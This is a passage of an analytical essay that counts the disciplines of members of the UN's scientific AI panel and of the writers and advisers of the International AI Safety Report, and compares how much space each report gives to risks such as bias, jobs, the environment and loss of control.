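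Machine learning researchers are a much smaller group. Seven members clearly belong to it: Yoshua Bengio, Tuka Alhanai, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran, Lior Rokach and Bernhard Schölkopf. Ten more do or lead AI research that now usually relies on learning from data, such as Anna Korhonen's work on language and Silvio Savarese's on generative AI. That makes 17, or 43% of the Panel. The UN describes another four too generally to classify, so the highest plausible figure is 21.

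The remaining ten people under computing work on other things. Four study how people use computers or how to display data, and two work on algorithms and optimisation. The others include Korolova, Wang and Qinghua Lu, who specialises in engineering responsible AI systems. A critic can therefore say that people from computing hold more than three-quarters of the seats, but it would be wrong to say that builders of learning systems do.

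Whether 31 is too many depends on the job. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the Panel had divided its work among seven groups, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript. Their subjects were:

- the science of AI;
- its uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
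- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- the management and reliability of AI systems.

Computer science is clearly the main discipline for the group on AI science, and arguably for the one on management and reliability. It is also very relevant to security. For the other four groups, most of the relevant research comes from other disciplines. Spread evenly across all the groups, the nine members from outside computing would average little more than one per group. Only one member, Teo, has worked as an economist, so the other members of the group on the economy must have come to the subject from other fields.

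The UN's biographies describe no member as a biologist, a political scientist, a historian or a specialist in international security. The Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the Panel's remit, which partly explains the lack of a security specialist, but not the lack of a biologist, since the Preliminary Report lists misuse of AI in biotechnology as a danger.

Most of the nine had also worked on AI before joining the Panel. Seven of their biographies mention it, all except Ressa's and Livingstone's. This is unsurprising, because the UN had asked for expertise in "artificial intelligence and related fields". But critics who want members with no professional stake in AI's importance would find few even among those from other disciplines.

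### How the UN describes the same people

The United Nations does not sort the members by discipline. It says they have backgrounds in three areas: core technical AI; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and AI policy, ethics and impact. These areas are topics, and a computer scientist can work in any of them, so a Panel that looks evenly spread across them may not be balanced by discipline.

Ressa, Coeckelbergh, Livingstone, Neznamov and Teo would fit in the third area, policy. So would at least eight of the members under computing, including Korolova, Heidari and Rita Orji, whose biographies mention responsible AI, democratic governance or effects on society. The third area has five members if those eight are counted under technical AI, and thirteen if they are counted under policy. The UN has a reasonable case that the Panel covers policy and ethics, but this doesn't show that most of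 the members covering those subjects were trained in law, politics or philosophy.

In her speech to the Assembly in June, Ressa described the members as physicists, philosophers, computer scientists, journalists, doctors, lawyers and economists, all in the plural. At the launch of the Preliminary Report on 1 July, she left out the lawyers and mentioned "a philosopher and yes, a journalist", according to the United Nations' transcript. By the recount, the only professions on her June list with more than one member are physics, with two, and computer science, with 31. Inter Press Service, a news agency, similarly reported that the members included computer scientists, economists, academics and human rights experts.

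The list of fields is accurate, but a reader who saw only the list would probably imagine several economists and several lawyers on the Panel. The difference between several and one matters a good deal to a government official deciding how far to trust the Panel on wages or liability.

### The Safety Report

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a short notice of the report's second edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that over 100 AI experts contributed, "representing diverse perspectives and disciplines". The claim is hard to check as it stands because those experts did very different jobs. Some wrote the text, some advised and some commented on a draft.

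The count is also rougher than the one for the UN Panel, because Bengio and colleagues list contributors by employer, without biographies. The figures here are based on what is generally known about each person's training and research, and are best read as ranges.

Of the 33 writers, eight clearly work in computing, including Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter, Stephen Casper, David Duvenaud and Sayash Kapoor. Seven more could be counted either in computing or in another field. Nicole Wheeler, for example, applies computing to the genetics of disease-causing microbes. Computing's share of the writers is therefore between 24% and 45%, depending on how those seven are counted. The other 18 work in other fields. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, is a philosopher, as are Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Elizabeth Seger. Sam Manning and Lucia Velasco work on economics, Cameron Jones is a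 cognitive scientist, and Scott Singer studies international relations. Many of the rest research AI policy.

The 24 Senior Advisers are a different sort of group. Fifteen are clearly from computing, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Clara Neppel of IEEE, an engineers' association, could go either way. Seven are from other fields:

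- the economist Daron Acemoglu;
- the political scientist Helen Margetts;
- the social scientist Alondra Nelson;
- the lawyers Vidushi Marda and Lee Tiedrich;
- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament;
- Jane Munga, who works on technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Computing's share of the advisers is thus between 63% and 71%.

The writers are more mixed by discipline than the advisers, however the doubtful cases are classified. Even if all seven doubtful writers were counted under computing and both doubtful advisers were not, computing would make up a smaller share of the writers than of the advisers. Another six writers would have to be counted under computing for the two shares to match.

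The counting rule matters here too. Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, and Yao has doctorates in physics and computer science. A count by first degree would classify Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, as a psychologist. This is a good reason to count people by their research field when it is known.

The table gives the results for both bodies.

**Members by discipline (own count; figures for the Safety Report are tentative)**

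| Group | Size | In computing | Share | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | 40 | 31 (range 28–35) | 78% (70–88%) | Two physicists; one member each from philosophy, medicine, journalism, economics, children's rights, environmental science and AI governance |
| Safety Report writers, 2026 | 33 | 8–15 | 24–45% | AI policy, philosophy, economics, cognitive science, international relations |
| Senior Advisers, 2026 | 24 | 15–17 | 63–71% | Law, economics, political science, social science, technology policy |
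| Expert Advisory Panel, July 2025 | 31 named | Not counted | – | At least 18 hold government or intergovernmental posts |
| Reviewers, 2026 | 48 organisations, 71 individuals | Not counted | – | Individuals include economists, psychologists and a lawyer |

A count of the Expert Advisory Panel by discipline would not mean much. The UK government's list of July 2025 names 31 nominees, at least 18 of whom work for governments, state agencies or international organisations, and an official's post seldom shows what they studied. Only about five nominees, including those of Brazil, China, Germany, India and Spain, hold posts plainly in computing research. The entry for South Korea repeats the title of Nigeria's nominee, evidently by mistake. Australia had not yet nominated anyone. It later chose Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency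 CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

The reviewers could only comment, but they include many of the kinds of specialist that critics say are missing elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues thank 71 people for informal reviews, including the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek, the psychologists Sander van der Linden and David Stillwell, and Tino Cuéllar, a lawyer and former judge. Thirty civil society organisations and 18 companies also reviewed the consolidated draft. Three of the civil society organisations have "law" in their names.

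Adding these groups together would hide the differences between them. Of the 57 writers and advisers, 23 to 32 are in computing, or roughly half. Someone defending the Safety Report as balanced could quote that figure, while a critic could quote the advisers' figure. The writers' figure is the most relevant because they produce the text.

Well under half of the Safety Report's writers come from computing, compared with more than three-quarters of the UN Panel's members. One might expect the reverse, because the Safety Report concentrates on the most capable AI systems, the topic on which computer scientists have the strongest claim to lead, while the UN Panel has to cover the economy, health, education and human rights. The Safety Report has at least two economists among its writers and another among its advisers, while the UN Panel has one. The composition claim is therefore right about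 the UN Panel and the Senior Advisers but wrong about the people who wrote the 2026 Safety Report.

Critics may find the writers' figure less reassuring than it looks. At least nine of the 33 work for organisations that specialise in advanced AI or extreme risks, including Forethought, Epoch AI, Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Several of them trained in philosophy, economics or policy, so they add to the number of disciplines, but they have chosen to work on the same problems as many of their colleagues from computing. A labour economist or a public health researcher who had never worked on AI safety might have different priorities, but a count by discipline doesn't distinguish economists who work on AI safety from those who don't.

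The contributors hold different views of AI. Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a Senior Adviser, have argued together that AI is a "normal" technology. Nelson, another Senior Adviser, has called for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety. Of these three, only Nelson comes from outside computing.

### People who serve on both

Five members of the UN Panel also contributed to the first full edition of the Safety Report in January 2025, according to the author list reproduced on the Social Science Research Council's MediaWell site: Bengio, Heidari, Ludermir, Ravindran and Schölkopf. Bengio, Ludermir and Schölkopf returned for the 2026 edition. The UN Panel and the Safety Report also draw on some of the same institutions. Lu, a member of the UN Panel, and Zhu, who represented Australia on the Expert Advisory Panel, are both research directors at CSIRO.

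All five people on both lists are in computing. This could easily happen by chance, because 31 of the UN Panel's 40 members are in computing. Five members drawn at random would all be from computing about one time in four. The overlap therefore does not show that either body prefers computer scientists when it looks for experienced people, but it does mean that the two bodies share experience of writing international assessments mainly through one discipline.

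Of the Safety Report's 24 Senior Advisers in 2026, 23 had also contributed to the 2025 edition. The only newcomer, Vincent Conitzer, is a computer scientist. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), contributed in 2025 but is not an adviser in 2026. That leaves Acemoglu as the only economist among the advisers, although the 2026 edition has a section on the labour market.

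### Complaints about employers and funders

Other critics of the UN Panel's membership are more concerned about members' financial ties than their disciplines. Oweke praises the Panel's "impressive array of experts from various regions and disciplines", but doubts that it can stay independent of large technology companies when four of its members work mainly for them. Judging by the UN's biographies, the four are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Savarese of Salesforce.

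All four are also in computing, so the two complaints partly overlap. If the UN replaced them with four economists from universities, computing's share would fall from 78% to 68% and nobody from those companies would remain. Replacing them with four computer scientists from universities would answer Oweke's concern but leave the balance of disciplines unchanged.

Tucker and colleagues, writing in Tech Policy Press, object that the UN names the Panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or the conditions attached. The UN has also not published declarations of the members' interests. The critics say this is not evidence of capture, but that readers cannot rule it out. In September, Ahmed (2026) went further, reporting in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the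 Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose technology it assesses, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest.

Changing the mix of disciplines would not resolve these complaints about undeclared interests, because economists and lawyers also take money from technology companies. A panel with ten of each could have just as many. If all 40 members made full declarations, governments would know who pays them, but the Panel would still have only one economist.

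### Who drafted, who was heard and who chaired

A head count weights all panel members equally, though they rarely have equal influence. On the UN Panel, members ranked the seven working groups and chose the one where they thought they could contribute most. According to the United Nations' transcript, Bengio told the Assembly that everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer to keep it on schedule, but that volunteer had no extra say in its decisions. After a meeting in Madrid in April, at least one volunteer from each group joined a smaller team that met weekly and made urgent editorial decisions.

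These arrangements could give the nine members from outside computing more or less influence than their share of the panel. If Livingstone drafted most of the text on children and Teo most of the text on wages, each had far more than one-fortieth of the influence on those pages. But the editorial team depended on volunteers, so a member with little time may have had no part in the late decisions about what to cut. Bengio explained the system but did not say who had joined which group or the editorial team.

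Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. The United Nations counts more than 60 virtual meetings in the three months after the first one in March, and Bengio estimated that most members attended two or three a week. Someone with a flexible university post can fit in that many meetings more easily than a doctor with patients or a lawyer with clients, so a demanding schedule may favour some professions whatever the panel's mix of disciplines.

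The United Nations also credits three people from the United Nations University with editing and drafting support for the members, and they answered to the Panel on content. It lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies as well, including three from UNESCO and two from the human rights office. Those staff may have brought knowledge of law or education that the members lacked. But Oweke explains that the governments that set up the Panel wanted the UN to keep to administration, so the rapporteurs should not have filled such gaps with their own findings.

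Outside specialists had a smaller role in the UN Panel's Preliminary Report than in the Safety Report, whose writers sent drafts to dozens of reviewers from other fields. The United Nations describes the Preliminary Report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, and Bengio told the Assembly only that the Panel might set up a mechanism for this consultation. The Panel's mix of disciplines therefore matters more, because it had no comparable outside review to catch what its members missed.

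The Panel worked by consensus. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. In this process, a lone economist can probably keep a weak claim about jobs out of the report by objecting to it, but getting a claim in is harder, because the economist has to persuade colleagues who may not know the methods behind it.

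The choice of chair can matter more than the choice of several ordinary members. The UN Panel's two co-chairs are a computer scientist and a journalist, so computing has half of the leadership and about three-quarters of the membership. Most of the Safety Report's writers come from outside computing, but Bengio, a computer scientist, alone has final say over the text. The report's writers did not necessarily cover the subjects they know best, although some did. Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student in computation, cognition and language, co-wrote the section on what current AI systems can do, according to the University of Cambridge.

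An exchange at the launch of the Preliminary Report shows why it matters who speaks for a panel. According to the United Nations' transcript, a Reuters journalist asked why the IMF and the World Bank seemed so unworried about the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. Bengio replied that economists have a rigorous tradition of waiting for strong evidence. He said studies of AI and jobs take a year or two, while the technology keeps advancing, so this caution "might not be appropriate now". He also said economists disagree mainly because they have different expectations of what AI will be able to do.

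Ressa defended the economists, attributing their reticence to honest uncertainty. She pointed out that the Preliminary Report draws on work by the IMF, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization. She also said she had learned a lot from the Panel's economist in Singapore, who had gone through much of the material with the members. The automatic transcript gives his name as "Leslie Cho", but she evidently meant Leslie Teo.

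Later in the same briefing, Bengio called for more independent research on AI's effects by social scientists and psychologists, so he was not dismissing other disciplines. But his answer about economists was a judgement on how much evidence a warning needs. Economists might well dispute that judgement, and the Panel's one economist was not among the speakers.

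## What the reports cover and how much weight each risk gets

The UN Panel's Preliminary Report covers rights, children and inequality at some length, while the 2026 Safety Report has no section on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment. Computer scientists hold more than three-quarters of the UN Panel's seats but make up less than half of the Safety Report's writers. If discipline decided which risks get weight, the UN Panel would probably have concentrated on the technology, and the Safety Report would have more on law and society.

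The table shows how much space each risk gets in the first full Safety Report (published by the UK government), the second (by Bengio and colleagues) and the United Nations' Preliminary Report. The Safety Report figures are page counts from the start of one section to the start of the next, taken from the contents pages, so any of them could be out by a page. The Preliminary Report has only 46 pages before its references and discusses many risks in several places, so its column gives rough lengths.

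**Space for each risk (in pages; "none" means no section of its own)**

| Risk | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 | Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content, fraud and other crime | 5 | 5 | Short passages, mostly on sexual deepfakes |
| Manipulation of opinion | 5 | 7 | About 4 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 | Over 1 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 | One paragraph and a few mentions |
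| Unreliable systems | 4 | 5 | Short passages |
| Bias | 8 | None | Short passages |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 | Short passages in several sections |
| Jobs | 9 | 5 | Part of a section on the economy |
| Gap between countries in AI research | 4 | None | About 2 |
| Market concentration | 5 | None | About 1½ |
| Environment | 11 | None | One paragraph and an entry under evidence gaps |
| Privacy | 5 | None | Short passages |
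| Copyright | 5 | None | Two passing mentions |
| Human autonomy | None | 7 | Part of a section that also covers culture and children |

Pages in the two Safety Reports may hold different amounts of text, so shares are a better guide than page counts. Malicious use has 26 pages in both editions, which is 30% of the pages on risks in 2025 and 51% in 2026. Systemic risks, which are harms from the wide use of AI across society, fell from 45% to 24%. Loss of control has two fewer pages in 2026, but its share rose from 11% to 16%, while jobs stayed at about 10%. The shares for malicious use and loss of control rose mainly because the 2026 edition left out other subjects.

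### Why the 2026 Safety Report is narrower

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that only the 2025 edition addressed some subjects, such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition also drops the sections on the gap between countries in AI research and the concentration of the AI market. These six subjects took up 38 of the 87 pages on risks in the 2025 edition. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw still lists concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews.

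Bengio writes in his foreword that the narrowing followed "extensive consultation", without naming the people consulted. He argues that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because the evidence there is very uncertain, and that a narrower report complements other assessments, including the UN Panel's.

If the writers chose subjects partly because the evidence was poor, a long section does not mean that they considered that risk more serious than one they left out. They could even have left out a risk because researchers already understood it fairly well.

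The focus on the frontier does not fully explain the choice of subjects. The largest models need the most computing power, so their energy and water use is at least as clearly a frontier issue as the effect of chatbots on office jobs. Yet the Safety Report kept its section on jobs and dropped the one on the environment. Under the report's rules, Bengio had the final say on which subjects to include.

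The hope that other assessments would cover the rest has so far been only partly met. When the second Safety Report came out, the UN Panel had written nothing, because the General Assembly had appointed it that same month. Five months later, the Preliminary Report covered market concentration and the gap between countries fairly well. But the environment, which had 11 pages in 2025, gets one paragraph on energy, water, minerals and electronic waste, and a note that nobody measures these impacts in a standard way. The report mentions copyright only twice, in a remark about training data and in a list of legal frameworks that may need to adapt. A government that relied on the two 2026 documents would learn almost nothing about copyright.

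It is hard to blame the narrowing on computer scientists because, by a tentative count, they made up a larger share of the writers in 2025, when the report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. That edition had 30 writers, including its scientific lead and lead writer, according to the UK government. At least 14 of them clearly came from computing, compared with 8 to 15 of the 33 writers in 2026, counted by the same method.

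Computer scientists do much of the research on those subjects. The 2025 writers included Emma Strubell, who has measured the energy that language models use, Florian Tramèr, who studies how models leak private data, and Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems for bias. None of them was a writer in 2026. Bengio may have settled the scope first and then recruited people to fit it, or the scope may have changed with the team. Either way, the Safety Report lost computer scientists who study existing harms, and critics who count only disciplines would have considered that progress.

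The 2026 edition covers responses to risk more broadly than the 2025 edition. The 2025 chapter on this subject was titled "Technical approaches to risk management", although it included five pages on societal challenges. The 2026 chapter is titled "Risk management" and has eight pages on how society can become more resilient, as well as a section on "technical and institutional challenges". More of the 2026 writers work on policy, so this change fits the idea that a team's backgrounds affect what it writes. However, the change concerns remedies, while the complaint about the panels is mostly about risks.

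### The Preliminary Report by domain

The UN Panel divided its findings into seven domains, one for each of its working groups. This guaranteed each group's subject a section, however few members knew the field. The next table gives each section's approximate length and the number of sources it cites.

**The Preliminary Report's findings by domain (own count)**

| Domain | Pages | Sources cited |
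|---|---|---|
| AI science | 4 | 7 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | 30 |
| Economy | 1½ | 21 |
| Security, systems and environment | 2½ | 16 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | 62 |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2½ | 62 |
| Management, governance and reliability | 2½ | 39 |

The economics section has about 700 words of main text and the AI science section only about 530, although the contents page makes it appear that AI science gets four pages and the economy one. The economics section runs well into a second page, while charts and a boxed explanation of language models fill the rest of the four pages on AI science. The AI science section also cites by far the fewest sources, even though the Panel has more experts in that domain than in any other. These experts may have felt less need to look things up, or they may have left the evidence on capabilities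 to an earlier chapter.

The Panel has one economist, and its economics section is dense and cautious. The Panel warns that most research concerns rich countries, large firms and formal employment, although two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. The forecasts it cites range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold. In that scenario, wages fall sharply, and workers' share of national income drops from about 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. The Panel concludes that the main open question is who would receive the gains.

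The section on human rights and democracy is more forceful. It cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated governments more favourably where the state controlled the media more tightly. It also cites experiments in which further training made models up to 51% more persuasive and changes to their instructions added another 27%. The members conclude from this that the "most urgent governance shift" is to regulate the systems that target and amplify messages instead of individual pieces of content. That comes close to a policy recommendation, which the Panel is not supposed to make. According to the United Nations' transcript of the launch, Maria Ressa called it the report's strongest directional claim.

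Children also get more attention than the Panel's membership would suggest, since only Sonia Livingstone specialises in their rights. The United Nations estimates that people have used AI to sexualise images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South. The Preliminary Report also discusses AI toys, emotional dependence on chatbots and deaths that families have blamed on them. The members plan a separate brief on child safety.

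The space a field gets does not simply match its number of members on the Panel. Livingstone and Leslie Teo are each the only member from their field, yet both subjects have substantial sections. Awa Bousso Dramé is the only environmental scientist, and the environment has a paragraph. Nobody on the Panel is a psychiatrist, but mental health comes up repeatedly.

The match is closer for members' own research topics. The boxed page on language models comes from an article that Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote. Anna Korhonen, a computer scientist who works on language, co-wrote the study behind the claim that AI serves only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. Exclusion by language appears throughout the report, with a map and an example of machine translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. The heading "Artificial intelligence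 can erode the shared reality" echoes a phrase that Ressa has used for years in her campaigning against disinformation.

This suggests that members did influence the contents, but more through their specialities than their disciplines. Much of the research behind the passages on neglected languages comes from computer scientists, though a reader might guess that a sociologist had pressed for them. Adding another computer scientist like Raji might do more to increase the coverage of discrimination than adding a lawyer who works on AI and catastrophe.

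### What the Panel says it does not know

The Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across the economy;
- what will happen to jobs;
- how far AI helps private groups to make chemical or biological weapons;
- the environmental cost of AI;
- the effects of its global supply chain;
- whether rules for AI work in practice;
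- how AI changes individuals and societies over time.

Economists, other social scientists, biologists and environmental scientists would do most of the research on these questions, none of which is mainly a computer science question. The list leaves out how capable AI will become and how likely people are to lose control of it, although Bengio told journalists at the launch that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in two years, or even six months.

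The omission is the best sign in the document that the Panel's mix of disciplines affected its judgement. Computer scientists may find it easier to spot weak evidence about jobs than about the future of their own technology. But the Panel calls the list a set of examples, and elsewhere it says that keeping AI agents under control is an unsolved problem. Someone can also be confident that no reliable method of control exists and still not know how likely a disaster is.

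A missing specialist might have helped with the entry on biological weapons. The members write, without citing a source, that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying dangerous agents. Tests on computer-based tasks support this claim. The laboratory trial with novices did not find a clear benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule one out. A biologist would probably have wanted the sentence to distinguish between the two kinds of evidence.

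### Do catastrophic risks come first?

Tucker and colleagues published their critique in Tech Policy Press a week after the Preliminary Report came out. They object that the Panel puts the most advanced systems and possible catastrophes first and deals much more briefly with the harm and inequality that today's AI already causes. They do not measure the coverage, so their description needs checking against the report.

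The United Nations' executive summary opens with the rapid progress of AI. The first of the eight sections in the main chapter on evidence is about capabilities outpacing governance, and the last is about human rights. AI science also comes first among the seven domains.

On risks, however, the executive summary starts with existing harms: sexual abuse material, deepfakes, harm to mental health, disinformation and cyberattacks. It notes that many of these fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. Possible catastrophic outcomes come in the next paragraph. The word "catastrophic" appears only twice in the report, excluding the references. Biological weapons, the standard example of a catastrophic misuse of AI, get far less space than they do in either Safety Report.

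The critics are right about some kinds of inequality and wrong about others. Four of the eight sections on evidence deal with who controls AI, who can use it and what they need to benefit from it. These sections give figures for the concentration of computing power (75% in the United States, 15% in China) and describe how countries that depend on foreign models lose control over standards and safeguards. That is a fair amount of coverage for a 46-page report.

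Tucker and colleagues have a strong case on discrimination by AI systems already in use, which the Panel covers in little detail. The Panel says that evidence of unjust outcomes is growing and that the harms often affect women, children and racial minorities. But it describes no case of an automated decision about hiring, welfare, credit or policing, all of which researchers have studied for years. The 2025 Safety Report had eight pages on bias.

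They are also right that the Panel depends on the companies whose evidence it distrusts. The members warn that developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and that governments mainly see the results developers choose to share. Yet the longest passage on cybersecurity describes what Anthropic's Mythos model can do, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Some comes from Mozilla, which used the model to improve its Firefox browser and reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Because Mozilla was working on its own product, its figures are a partial check on Anthropic's claims.

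The critics' complaint about existing law is harder to judge. They wanted the Panel to build on instruments such as the EU's AI Act, the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and China's rules on algorithms. They fear that calling such rules inadequate will encourage governments to act arbitrarily. They cite an American export-control order of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days before officials reversed the order.

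The main text of the Preliminary Report discusses none of those four instruments by name. It does mention a European duty to report serious incidents, and a study of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities that offers a practical method for assessing effects on human rights. The Panel's members write that most of the instruments needed already exist and that the open question is how to apply them, but the main text explains little about what the main laws require.

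Two other critics object to how the Panel frames the subject, which page counts don't measure. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems. The Panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and does not mention designers or their aims. Salvaggio compares this definition with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU and argues that human developers are gradually disappearing from the language of AI policy.

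The rest of the document is less one-sided than its definition. In the section on market concentration, the Panel says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself praises a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The definition's wording still matters, because officials may copy it into a law or treaty without the qualifications that appear later in the report.

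McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that since 2019 the UN has treated the spread of AI as necessary for economic development, and that the Preliminary Report continues this approach. The Panel warns that a few companies hold too much power, but it also favours a rapid spread of AI in poorer countries, and that spread would require those companies' investment and equipment. McNeil thinks deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political, even for a panel that promises to be balanced. If he is right, a panel with more economists could still have assumed that economic development requires the spread of AI.

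The impression that catastrophe came first may come partly from how the UN presented the document. Ressa told journalists that its three headlines were that progress is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". In the same release, Ressa spoke about the risk of losing AI's benefits, and a UN official spoke about inequality. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) opens with a sentence that closely resembles Bengio's statement but attributes the warning to the whole Panel.

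Before Tucker and colleagues wrote, the co-chairs had already answered part of their complaint, the suggestion that the most alarmed members got their way. Ressa told journalists that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it, and she drew attention to the section on rights. Her remarks do not explain how the Panel ranked its subjects, and the members write only that they focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, without saying what made them pressing.

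### Other explanations for the emphasis

The two bodies' mandates explain much of the difference between the Safety Report and the Preliminary Report. According to the UK government (2025), the Safety Report's task is to synthesise research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI models. The General Assembly asked the UN Panel to cover opportunities and impacts as well, and most of the UN's members are developing countries with an interest in access to AI. Even a panel of 40 computer scientists would have had to write about farming and schools under that mandate.

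Mandates only partly explain what the reports cover. The Safety Report's contents changed a great deal between 2025 and 2026, although its origin was the same. The UN Panel's mandate excludes military uses, which explains why autonomous weapons are missing and limits what the members can say about biological and chemical weapons. They could still discuss private groups that might make such weapons, but they say very little about them, and the lack of a biologist on the panel could be part of the reason.

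The state of the research explains only part of how much space each risk gets. Coverage of the environment fell from 11 pages to none within 13 months, which would not have happened if reviewers simply followed the published literature. The literature may have more influence on what a section says than on which sections a report includes. For example, the UN Panel's caution about jobs reflects conflicting studies. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground compared with other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

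Bengio's own views plausibly influenced all three documents. He has warned publicly about loss of control, which all three cover. By 2026 the Safety Report also listed his affiliation with LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. He had the final say on both editions of that report, but on the UN Panel he was one of two co-chairs and needed his colleagues' agreement. The Preliminary Report has much less on loss of control than the Safety Reports, as one would expect if his influence was weaker there, but its wider mandate and shorter length would have had the same effect.

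Bengio led or co-led all three, so his presence alone cannot explain the differences between them, though a change in his views or in his power to act on them could. The three documents also cannot show what an economist or a lawyer would have produced as chair, because there is no such case to compare.

The features the two reports share are weak evidence about computer scientists in general, because one report relies partly on the other. The Preliminary Report cites the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times, on subjects that include safety testing, open models and the quality of existing rules. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is good or wait until it may be too late. A government that found the same warning in both might wrongly think that the two panels had reached it separately.

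Haste is the remaining explanation, and the Preliminary Report shows many signs of it. The members wrote it in about a month and a half. The figures on persuasion, the Danish data on jobs and a statistic about attacks on coding agents all appear twice, as if nobody had time to merge different groups' drafts. A cross-reference meant for the section on measuring AI points to the section on market concentration.

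Some of the errors are substantive. According to the economics section, about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes the date to 1945 and omits that the figure is for the United States. A passage on elections cites articles of the European Court of Human Rights, but the articles belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the court applies. A human rights lawyer would probably have spotted that mistake at once.

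Having the right specialist did not prevent every mistake, though. The economics section gives 1.2% a year as a forecast of AI's contribution to productivity, but its footnote presents the same figure simply as productivity growth, which would include gains unrelated to AI.

Haste may also have made the members' backgrounds matter more. People with six weeks to write tend to use research they already know, including their own, and have little time to ask outsiders what they have missed. This would explain the page based on Schölkopf's article and the frequent use of the Safety Report. It would also mean that a panel with a different mix of members, working just as fast, would have overlooked different things.

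The Panel's next annual report, due in May 2027, will help show whether the gaps in 2026 came from haste or from the Panel's composition. The same 40 people are due to serve until 2029, but this time they will have had most of a year, and they have promised to consult other scientists. They also plan briefs on the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. If coverage of discrimination and the environment is still thin in 2027, lack of time will no longer be a good excuse. If coverage improves with the same members, the deadline and the lack of outside review are the more likely causes of the 2026 gaps.

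## Surveys and forecasts that compare disciplines

Researchers can compare disciplines by asking people from different fields the same questions, though they cannot test how the Safety Report would differ with an economist as chair. Surveys on climate change and nuclear waste have found clear differences between disciplines. Economists and computer scientists make similar forecasts of how AI will advance and spread, but economists and AI specialists disagree more about how very capable AI would affect growth and workers. There is much less evidence on how disciplines' views of catastrophic risks compare, although critics accuse the UN Panel of giving those risks too much prominence.

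### Climate damage and nuclear waste

In *Expert opinion on climate change*, the economist William Nordhaus (1994) reported in-depth interviews with 19 experts from the social and natural sciences. He asked them how much economic harm several scenarios of global warming would cause. The range of answers was "enormous", and natural scientists expected far more damage than mainstream economists did.

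Nineteen interviews are enough to show a wide gap, but too few to measure it precisely. The disagreement still mattered for policy, because when other researchers built this kind of uncertainty about damage into economic models, they usually found that deeper cuts in emissions made economic sense.

*Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), a critique of later economic studies, argues that the economists had not simply overlooked the climate science. Climate scientists had warned in a paper that several parts of the climate system, including Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet, could this century pass a tipping point, beyond which a little more warming causes a large change. Economists' estimates of damage typically assume that none of them will do so before 2100. Nordhaus cited the scientists' paper to justify leaving tipping points out.

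The critique is one side of a long dispute, but if it describes the episode correctly, access to a field's papers does not always make up for the absence of its experts. Nordhaus had the relevant paper and drew a much more reassuring conclusion from it than the climate scientists did.

*Gauging economic consensus on climate change* has since found economists more alarmed about climate change than they had been five years earlier. The survey was sent to every economist who had published climate research in the field's leading journals, and 738 replied. They expected climate change to slow global growth and increase inequality. The survey did not include natural scientists, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap between them and economists remains.

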